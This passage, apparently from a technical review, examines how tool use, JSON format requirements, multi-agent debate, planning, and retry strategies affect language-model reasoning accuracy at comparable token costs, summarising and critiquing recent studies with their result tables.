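The 33-point loss for DeepSeek probably overstates the weakness of code. The code prompt was only an instruction to write Python that prints the final answer. It included no worked example and no suggestion to inspect the table first, whereas the prose prompt encouraged step-by-step thinking. Adding two worked examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the code-specialized models, from 19.5% to 25.7%. An agent that could run part of a program, check the output and fix the code might do much better.

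Still, an interpreter can fix only some errors. Wang and colleagues sorted 98 wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in prose with thinking on by the first mistake it couldn't recover from. In 73% the model had misunderstood the question or the table, and in 7% it picked the wrong cells. Only 17%, or about 17 answers, were calculation errors, so perfect arithmetic would have added at most 4 or 5 points to its score of 73.6%. Writing a program also creates new ways to fail, because the model must first turn irregular LaTeX into data.

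This is compatible with the earlier finding by Su and colleagues that code sometimes held up better than prose when they cut a model's tokens. Their AIME problems are a few sentences of precise mathematics, which are much easier to turn into a program than a page of LaTeX.

### Losing accuracy with a calculator

Tools can lower accuracy even on simple problems. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models GSM8K word problems, most of them padded with irrelevant or redundant sentences. In one condition the models wrote a chain of thought, and in another they had a calculator and were told to use it for all arithmetic. Three further conditions were meant to show what caused any loss in accuracy.

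| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.7% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| Tool-style prompt and answer format, no calculator | 86.8% | 84.8% | 78.6% |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 48.8% | 30.6% | 50.9% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | 52.1% | 75.8% |
| Calculator that always returns the correct final answer | 82.2% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

The working calculator lowered accuracy by 14 to 33 points compared with a chain of thought. The irrelevant sentences were not the main cause, since GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy also fell from 93.2% to 75.4% on the original problems.

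Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the procedure of calling a tool. They measure its effect as the drop from the second row to the third, which is 38 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and attribute a 28-point recovery to the working calculator. The 38-point figure is inflated because the prompt forbids the model to do arithmetic itself, so a calculator that returns nothing useful leaves it with no permitted way to get the answer. Some of those points therefore measure the effect of a broken tool, and repairing the tool recovers them.

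The overall loss doesn't have that problem, but the two prompts differ in more than the calculator. The chain-of-thought prompt asks for the working before the answer, while the tool prompt asks for the final answer before the explanation. The models also made only 1.1 to 1.5 calculator calls per problem on average. They may therefore have replaced several written steps with a single expression and left out part of the problem.

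An attempted fix supports this explanation, at least for the smallest model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model was about to answer too early. The classifier then sent the model back to the calculator, with an instruction to reason in words before the next call. On problems the classifier hadn't seen, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 74.9%, still about 8 points below chain of thought. GPT-4.1-mini hardly improved.

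The models also sometimes failed to use correct results. Even when the calculator returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong one almost 18% of the time, making it less accurate than it was without a calculator.

A calculator adds little on problems this easy. GPT-4.1-mini failed 780 problems with the useless calculator and solved them with the working one, but it also solved 744 of them with a chain of thought. This is good evidence against forcing a capable model to use a calculator for grade-school arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence about long calculations, where written arithmetic is unreliable.

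### Better answers with thinner reasoning

Harder mathematics problems involve more calculation that a tool can do. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected competition problems for which Python is useful but not enough to reach a full solution. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems with and without a code interpreter, which the models could use when they chose. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 then compared the two solutions and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors.

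| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Judge preferred the solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

Only o4-mini gained the 19.3 points that the abstract gives as the maximum. The average gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy. The claim that reasoning consistently gets worse is also too strong, because the judge preferred the solutions with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most.

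The content of the solutions changed less, but more consistently. All seven models left out more of the steps in a reference solution when they used code, 48.8% on average compared with 46.2% without it. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a valid solution by another method also counts as missing steps. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also describe a real failure, in which a model asked for the minimum of an expression may try many values by computer, report the smallest and never show that nothing smaller exists. Arithmetic errors became rarer with code, while unsupported assumptions and gaps in logic became more common.

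Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, but the judge preferred the new solutions to the model's earlier code-assisted ones 52.7% of the time. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user, since a numerical search is enough for someone who wants the number and can check it, but not for someone who needs a proof.

### When delegation pays

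Handing a calculation to code works when the task is exactly specified, running it takes little compute, and the model translates the problem correctly. Adding up thousands of transactions under fixed rules usually meets all three conditions. Deciding which transactions a vaguely worded policy covers is not exactly specified, so someone has to settle what the policy means before a program can apply it.

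How reliably a model translates problems for a tool affects how many steps a task must have before the tool improves accuracy. If execution is exact, accuracy with the tool is the share of problems that the model translates correctly and whose results it reports correctly. The fitted curve for GPT-4o is a rough guide to the accuracy of its written reasoning. By that curve, a model that handles the tool correctly 90% of the time would gain from delegating any task of five steps or more. A model that does so 50% of the time would gain only on tasks of more than 22 steps. Both thresholds would be higher for a newer model with more reliable written reasoning.

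A tool also adds input tokens through its description, its results and any rereading of the prompt, and these can cost more than the output tokens it saves. If the token counts for GPT-4o are all output, the solver saved 1,535 output tokens per problem. If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, the tool could add about 9,200 input tokens per problem before the saving disappeared. A calculator call that replaces 50 output tokens of easy arithmetic could add only 300, and the tool's description alone may take that many.

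The interpreter should do the arithmetic, but the model should still do the reasoning that leads to it. A model answering a question about a messy table can first work out in words which rows and columns it needs, then write the program. A program that crashes is easy to catch and rerun, but one that answers the wrong question can run without any sign of error. Testing the model on a few dozen problems with known answers is enough to show whether it has a serious weakness in translating questions into code, provided that someone reads the programs behind the wrong answers.

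## Requiring answers in JSON or another fixed format

A program has to find a model's answer in the text before it can use it, so developers often require JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this makes models reason worse, partly because "requiring JSON" can mean several things.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In one GSM8K problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours each week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. If she works 45 hours, she earns 400 + 5 × 12 = $460. A developer might want the solution in three fields:

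`{"reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60", "answer": 460, "currency": "USD"}`

The schema says that the reasoning is text, the answer is a whole number and the currency is a three-letter code.

A developer who only asks for this format in the prompt may get something else. The model can write "$460" with a dollar sign, add a friendly introduction, or work through the problem before it starts the JSON. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that can't continue a valid output. The first character has to be an opening brace, and after `"answer":` the model can only write a number. Some companies offer a looser "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields.

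The order of the fields matters because a model writes from left to right. If the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model gives a direct answer followed by a justification that cannot affect that answer. A reasoning model is less exposed to this problem because it can do its hidden reasoning before it starts the formatted output.

### The 2024 claim

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions significantly reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

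One of their tasks was to join the last letters of four names. JSON mode was much less accurate on it than a simple request for JSON, because GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response. When the models answered in free text and then converted the result to JSON, accuracy was nearly the same as with free text alone. JSON mode improved accuracy on some classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

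Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer feature that enforces a full schema. With this feature, the model scored lower on GSM8K than in free text (91.7% versus 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task (86.1% versus 83.1%). Both gaps are smaller than the variation between differently worded free-text prompts.

The same year, .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, replied with Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt found that a JSON-mode prompt from the study included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or describe the fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt, with the reasoning field first and a worked example, and ran it on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the last-letter task was 73% when the prompt only included a request for JSON and 77% when the format was enforced, a difference of about six answers out of 150. This is decent evidence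 that enforcement didn't do much harm on this task, but weak evidence for Kurt's claim that it helps.

### The request or the decoder

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and logic puzzles, with responses in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats all put the reasoning before the answer, so the results can't be explained by models having to answer before they reason.

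| Condition | Average accuracy | Responses in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Requesting the format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. All six models lost accuracy on average, though the request lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points for Olmo 3.1 32B, compared with 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it even when the format was requested but not enforced.

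Averages like these can hide a large drop for a particular model and benchmark. On MATH-500, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy fell 11.9 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 22.8 points when the decoder enforced it.

One possible reason for the loss is that models wrote less. The formatted response was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of the comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers most often changed from right to wrong when the formatted response was much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, and response length may also vary more on questions that are hard for the model.

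Three of the four commercial models did slightly better when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt the three newer models on average either, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's MATH-500 score by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders in which it said it would solve the problem, instead of doing the calculation. This is probably because OpenAI trained it for enforced JSON and the skill didn't carry over to XML.

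### The same content in prose

A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer than one that asks for free text, and it often asks for more content. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controlled for this with a prompt that asks for the same content in prose.

The JSON prompt in this study requires the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value and its role, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, and give the inputs and a check for each step. The model must then describe another way to verify the result before giving the final answer. The prose prompt requires the same content under plain headings. The baseline prompt is only an instruction to think step by step and give a number. Nothing enforced the JSON format, so the study tests prompting for JSON rather than constrained decoding.

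These are the average scores over three runs on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH:

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | Not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's accuracy fell 8 points when it had to supply the extra content and another 28 when that content had to be in JSON. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding drops were about 9 and 19 points. Sonnet lost almost no accuracy. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, JSON changed accuracy by 4 points at most.

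Fan concludes that a fixed format reduces accuracy more when a model has less spare capacity. Keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with the mathematics for that capacity, and a model already near its limit can't do both.

### How much of the loss was truncation

For Haiku, there is a simpler explanation. All these responses had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached it. Fan reran them with more room:

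| Haiku's condition | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON, 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

The higher token limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points. It also raised Haiku's JSON score to 84.0%, above the 80.7% it scored with detailed prose, which undermines the comparison with prose. With enough tokens, there is no sign that JSON had any drawback for Haiku beyond the extra content.

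This also changes the comparison with Sonnet. On the problems that both models solved step by step, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665, so Sonnet had far more room left for those fields. That room is a kind of spare capacity, but a higher token limit can also provide it.

GPT-4o-mini's results are the better evidence for Fan's theory. None of its responses were cut off, and quadrupling the token limit only raised its JSON score from 34% to 36%, so its 19-point gap between prose and JSON needs an explanation other than truncation.

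### A light schema costs much less

Fan also varied how much the JSON had to contain. The light schema has one reasoning field and an answer. The medium one has an approach, a list of steps and an answer, and the heavy one is the detailed schema above.

| Model | Step by step | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
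| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

All four models did about as well with the light schema as with free text. So JSON by itself barely reduced accuracy, and the losses came from filling in a long form while solving a hard problem.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17.0% when it could give only an answer. The other three models lost little accuracy, which seems odd if they answered without written reasoning. They may have written some before the JSON, since nothing prevented it and models often do this when asked for only an answer.

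Sonnet's 93% score with the heavy schema is uncertain, because two later reruns gave 60% and 63%. Its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. Even so, a change that hurts only the heavy-schema score would mean that this schema can make Sonnet less accurate.

Even a stronger model may be slightly less accurate in JSON when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 AIME problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON. With JSON, it missed ten problems it had solved in free text and solved three it had missed, a difference that could be due to chance.

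### Forced function calls

Many applications get structured output through function calling, in which the model fills in the arguments of a tool call. The developer can make the call optional or required. Fan compared these interfaces with GPT-4o-mini on the same 100 problems. The last column shows the number of tokens divided by the accuracy.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Tokens per correct answer |
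|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 | 1,253 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 | 855 |
| Heavy JSON by request | 34% | 852 | 2,506 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 | 3,280 |

Heavy JSON used 13% more tokens than free text and got 26 fewer problems right. JSON mode used the fewest tokens per correct answer. Its accuracy was 9 points lower than with free text, which isn't a statistically significant difference, but with only 100 problems the loss could well be real.

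The forced tool call scored so poorly because the model wrote the arguments without reasoning first. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both scored 57%. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the tool, while GPT-4o wrote text as well as a tool call in 70 of 100 responses. Claude's interface lets the model write text before the call, and Haiku scored 88% that way.

### Reason first, format later

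If solving a problem and formatting the answer interfere with each other, doing them one after the other should help. Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then convert the solution to JSON within the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. Haiku therefore recovered 80% of the accuracy it had lost relative to free text, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%.

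The JSON at the end had only three main fields and was much lighter than the heavy schema, so some of this recovery may come from the simpler format rather than the order. In the earlier comparison, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3% with the light schema and no separate reasoning phase. Deleting unnecessary fields might therefore work as well as adding a separate reasoning phase.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using one call to get a free-text answer and a second to reformat it. Compared with a single formatted response, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. Switching on the model's thinking mode improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11. On GPQA, though, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher with two calls than in plain free text. Reformatting shouldn't improve an answer, so either the second call did more reasoning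 or the scoring program had missed answers in the free text.

The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens if it rewrites the whole solution, but costs much less if it only extracts the answer. Suppose the first call writes 752 tokens, and the second reads them and writes 10. If an input token costs a sixth as much as an output token, the second call adds the equivalent of about 135 output tokens (752/6 + 10), or 18%.

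A model can also reason freely and then format its answer in a single call. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes without constraints until it produces a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding. In later tests by the same group, this added fewer than 15 tokens per response.

### Why masking should not hurt

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that constrained decoding has been blamed for problems with other causes. It proves that enforcing the format can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format all stay the same.

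Suppose the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer, which is T tokens long. At each step, the decoder removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. If Z₁ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step, Z₂ at the second and so on, all measured along the path to the right answer, then

P(right answer, enforced) = P(right answer, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

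No Z can be larger than 1, so the probability of the right answer either rises or stays the same.

For example, suppose that at the first step of a two-token answer, the model gives 80% to the right token, 10% to a wrong but permitted one and 10% to a forbidden one. At the second step, it gives 75% to the right token and 25% to a forbidden one. Enforcement raises the chance of the right answer from 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% to 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.75), or about 89%. The result also holds if the model always picks the most likely token, because a right token that is already the most likely stays so when forbidden tokens are removed.

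The proof holds only if the constraint permits the right answer. Accuracy rises only if the decoder also blocks something the model might otherwise have written before reaching that answer.

The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers was 17.4 points, for Llama3-8B on the last-letter task. Enforcing JSON after free reasoning left its accuracy at 53.6%. Adding a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. The whole gain came from this rule, which gave the decoder information about the answer. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya", and the rule made it write "oyaa". In another, it put spaces between the letters. An unconstrained second model that extracted the answers from Llama's free reasoning reached 68.7%.

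The scoring also favours enforcement in the tests of full JSON responses. A response with a correct answer still counts as wrong if the JSON is surrounded by prose or by Markdown code marks. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it. The 0% reflects formatting rather than poor arithmetic, because only 0.2% of the unenforced responses passed the strict format check. Someone whose software rejects such responses would get the full benefit of enforcement, but a line of code that strips the extra marks might do nearly as well.

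### A 25-point loss from enforcement

Verma got a result that seems to contradict the proof. Three models answered 200 GSM8K questions with thinking off, in free text, with JSON requested, and with JSON enforced:

| Model | Free text | Requested | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting the format changed accuracy only slightly, and improved it for two of the three models. Enforcing it lowered Llama's accuracy by 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the loss comes from the decoder, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. But the other two models lost less than 5 points when the format was enforced, so the disagreement is mostly about Llama.

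Llama's reasoning probably changed, which would reconcile its result with the proof. When the prompt only asks for JSON, a model can work through the problem first and add the JSON at the end, but if the decoder enforces JSON from the first token, all the working has to fit into the fields. The proof doesn't cover this case, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that constraints on the reasoning can help or hurt. In their tests with enforcement, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on the last-letter task when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first.

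Verma doesn't include the schema or the responses, so this remains a guess. The schema probably left some room for reasoning, since Qwen3-8B is unlikely to have reached 93.9% without it. Llama may have used that room badly, by reasoning too briefly or, if the grammar allowed it, by giving the answer before the reasoning.

The size of the measured drop in accuracy can also depend on how the responses are scored. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the right answers in the unenforced responses were in broken JSON. If we count only the right answers that a program could use, the share fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

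Ray's other experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Every output was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

If the decoder permitted exactly what the model had been writing, something other than enforcement must have caused this. The order of the fields may have changed, because a validity check usually accepts any order while a decoder may impose one. The cause could also be spacing or a difference between the two prompts. A developer who checked only that the JSON was valid would have missed any of these.

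Tool calls can also be valid in format but wrong in content without enforcement. When Verma tested function calls, Llama-3.1-8B always produced a valid format, but only 55.5% of its calls had the right function and arguments. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. The same model lost 25.3 points on GSM8K with enforcement. Since a simple function call needs little written reasoning, this difference fits the idea that enforcement lowered the model's GSM8K score by disrupting its reasoning.

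For hard problems, it is safest to let the model reason in free text and enforce a format only on a short final answer. If everything has to go in one JSON object, the reasoning field should come before the answer, and the schema should leave out anything the software doesn't use. A developer can compare requesting the format with enforcing it by running both on a few hundred real inputs and counting the outputs that are both usable and correct.

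## Planning, checking and clear specifications at the same token cost

A pipeline that plans, answers and checks in separate model calls may use many times as many tokens as a single answer, since each call must include the question and its own instructions. If the pipeline is more accurate, the improvement may come from the planning and checking or from the extra tokens.

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed the results for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the most common of the five first answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the debate and 67.0% for a single answer. The discussion used extra tokens and lowered accuracy by about 3 points, although the debate as a whole was still 4.5 points more accurate than a single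 answer.

### Giving the simpler method the same budget

If K copies debate for T rounds, they make K × T calls, and from the second round each copy also reads the other K − 1 answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts the total into the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens:

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the written answer's share of the tokens in one call. For five copies and three rounds, with r at one half, k is 15 + 40 × 0.5 = 35. The fair opponent is therefore a vote over 35 answers, not five. (Weighting tokens by price would lower this figure, because the extra tokens are all input.)

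To show that a structured method helps, a study has to compare it with a simpler method that used at least as many tokens. A comparison with a simpler method that used no more tokens is enough to show that it doesn't help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a result for several independent answers. In 53 of the 123, the system did no better than the several independent answers. Most of those 53 systems had led the single answer by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of multi-agent systems, so these numbers don't show how often such systems fail in general.

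In a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, debate scored 56.7% on 250 exam questions and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra tokens used in debate did not measurably improve accuracy. The debates ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

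Discussion can help more when each copy is given different evidence. In a puzzle of that kind, debate scored 18.2% and a vote among five copies that couldn't exchange messages scored 7.7%. However, random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single call given all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

Reading can also take up the space a model needs for reasoning. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) gave each copy of a model a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing together. Suppose the limit is 2,000, the question and instructions take 200, and each message from another copy takes 300. A copy working alone has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning, but one in a group of five has 600. Across 980 combinations of model, task, limit and group size, voting without discussion matched or beat debate in 93%. It was significantly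 better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap between voting and debate was 42 points at a limit of 1,200 tokens and less than one point by 6,000.

Structured systems can outperform simpler agents that use at least as many tokens. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents DOLORES, a system that divides a task among many reasoning threads. For each of four benchmarks, the researchers ran the strongest simpler agent enough times to use at least as many tokens as DOLORES, then took a majority vote of its answers. DOLORES still scored higher on all four, though on one the margin was small (0.346 against 0.337). Voting helped little because the simpler agent tended to fail in similar ways on separate runs.

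### A planner and a checker on financial questions

Nolasque and colleagues tested planning and checking on 1,000 questions about company reports. Each question requires at least two calculations on figures from text and tables. GPT-5.4 mini answered every question with two systems at 14 budgets, from 250 to 42,000 output-equivalent tokens (with input weighted by its lower price).

The simpler system searches the evidence using the question, then calls the model once to answer. The other system first calls the model to plan the search. After retrieving the evidence, it drafts an answer and passes the draft to a program without access to the right answer. The program checks whether the cited evidence exists, whether the numbers come from it, and whether the arithmetic, units and dates are consistent. If the draft fails and the budget allows, the system tries to repair it or writes another.

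| Budget in output-equivalent tokens | Single call | Planner, checker and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, planning used so much of the budget that the second system drafted an answer for only about 1% of the questions. At 1,500, it had room for a plan and one draft, and it solved 78 questions that the single call missed while missing 44 that the single call solved. The plan probably helped by finding better evidence. The checker can't explain the lead, because the budget left no room to replace or repair a draft it rejected. At every larger budget, the second system stayed 3 to 5 points ahead.

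The main weakness is that the single call was limited to 256 output tokens, which is 0.6% of the top budget of 42,000 tokens. Larger budgets only gave it more retrieved text. The study therefore shows that planning and checking work better than reading more evidence, but not that they work better than a longer chain of thought. It also did not test voting, although 42,000 tokens would have been enough for 28 single calls at the 1,500-token budget.

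*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports the reverse pattern on questions that require combining several facts. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.2% with a sequence of calls and 33.3% with a single call. With 1,000 tokens, the single call scored 55.1% and the sequence 50.7%, and the single call stayed ahead at larger budgets. The sequence's lead at 100 tokens probably comes from its visible text, which the budget doesn't count. At that budget, it wrote 527 visible words per question, compared with 138 for the single call.

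Amcalar and Cinar (2025), in *BRAID*, report much larger gains from planning. One model draws a flowchart for solving a question, and another follows it. GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 19.9% to 53.7%. Both authors did the work at OpenServ Labs, where Amcalar is chief technology officer. For each answering model, they report only the best result across the models that drew flowcharts, which makes the method look better. They also argue that the cost of a flowchart becomes negligible when many requests share it, but each flowchart in their tests was for a single question. Part of the gain may come from a stronger model partly solving the question when it drew the flowchart.

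### One long chain or several short ones

A user can put extra tokens into one longer chain of reasoning, or have the model answer several times and take a vote. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared these options at equal numbers of thinking tokens. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model normally thought for 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. The researchers lengthened its reasoning by repeatedly adding "Wait", a method called budget forcing. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. When they instead divided 16,000 tokens among separate chains and took a vote, accuracy was about 10 points above its normal level and about 22 points above that of the single long chain.

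The long chain was a weak baseline, however, because about 15,600 of its tokens came from forcing the model to continue. All the models tested were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave five open-weight models three, six or nine attempts at each question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The attempts were either independent or sequential, with each building on the earlier ones. Sequential attempts were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with sequential attempts and 30.0% with independent ones. On GPQA Diamond, Kimi K2 scored 74.8% with sequential attempts and 73.7% with independent ones.

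The cap of 4,096 tokens may explain much of the difference on AIME. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens may have no answer for the vote, while the next attempt in a sequence can continue the unfinished work. The budgets also don't count the tokens used to reread earlier attempts. If all six attempts in a sequence used all 4,096 tokens and each reread everything before it, they would add 61,440 input tokens. At a sixth of the output price, these would raise the cost by about 42%.

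When Gu, De and colleagues (2026) set no thinking budget in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, independent attempts did better than successive ones on both AIME 2025 and programming problems. Prompt length did not explain the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 62%. But when the model could see its earlier solutions, it thought much less and produced more similar solutions. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens, so the successive attempts also used less reasoning.

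Voting can't replace a chain of thought when each step depends on the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 on long tasks carried out turn by turn. At each turn, the model gave many answers without thinking, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would, and the most common answer was kept. Voting helped slightly, but much less than a chain of thought, as Li, Liu and colleagues' theory of serial computation would predict.

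### Repairing a failed attempt or starting again

Repairing a failed answer can work less well than starting afresh, even when the feedback is reliable. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared the two on hard mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and returns an error message when a proof fails. With four attempts per problem, Qwen3.6-27B (with thinking off) solved 45 of 167 problems when it started afresh and 40 when it was given an earlier failed proof and its error message. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained for such proofs, solved 34 of 137 afresh and 12 by repair.

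In a longer test, each model had up to 64 attempts at 11 problems. The repair prompts accumulated failed proofs and errors, so each repair attempt used over 9,000 input tokens on average, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt.

| Comparison | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts, 64 tries | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Repair, 64 tries | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Repair minus fresh, 200,000 total tokens each | −25.9 points | −73.5 points |

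Repair compares best when only output tokens are counted. Even then, Qwen with repair did no better than draw level, at 20,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-Prover with repair was 28.2 points behind at 5,000. Qwen's losses are uncertain because there were so few problems. The evidence that repair offered no advantage is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Copying is a likely reason for the poor results. When the prompt showed a failed proof without its error message, Qwen reproduced that proof exactly in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. Showing a failed proof of a different theorem reduced these figures to 0.6% and 1.6%, and more of the new proofs succeeded. The error message helped Qwen, which solved only 18 problems when given the failed proof alone, but most of that benefit offset the harm from showing the proof. Li and Li note that a system with stronger models, library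 search and a managed history has done better with repair than with repeated fresh attempts, so their result applies to simple loops that show the model its raw failures.

A language model is a much less reliable checker than Lean. *Dual-Track CoT* (Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both to write each step of a solution and to score it from 0 to 3, with a hint for rewriting weak steps. With prompts alone, this system answered 24% of 50 GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 78% for a single ordinary response. The paper calls that baseline both "direct-answer" and "Plain CoT", so it probably included written steps.

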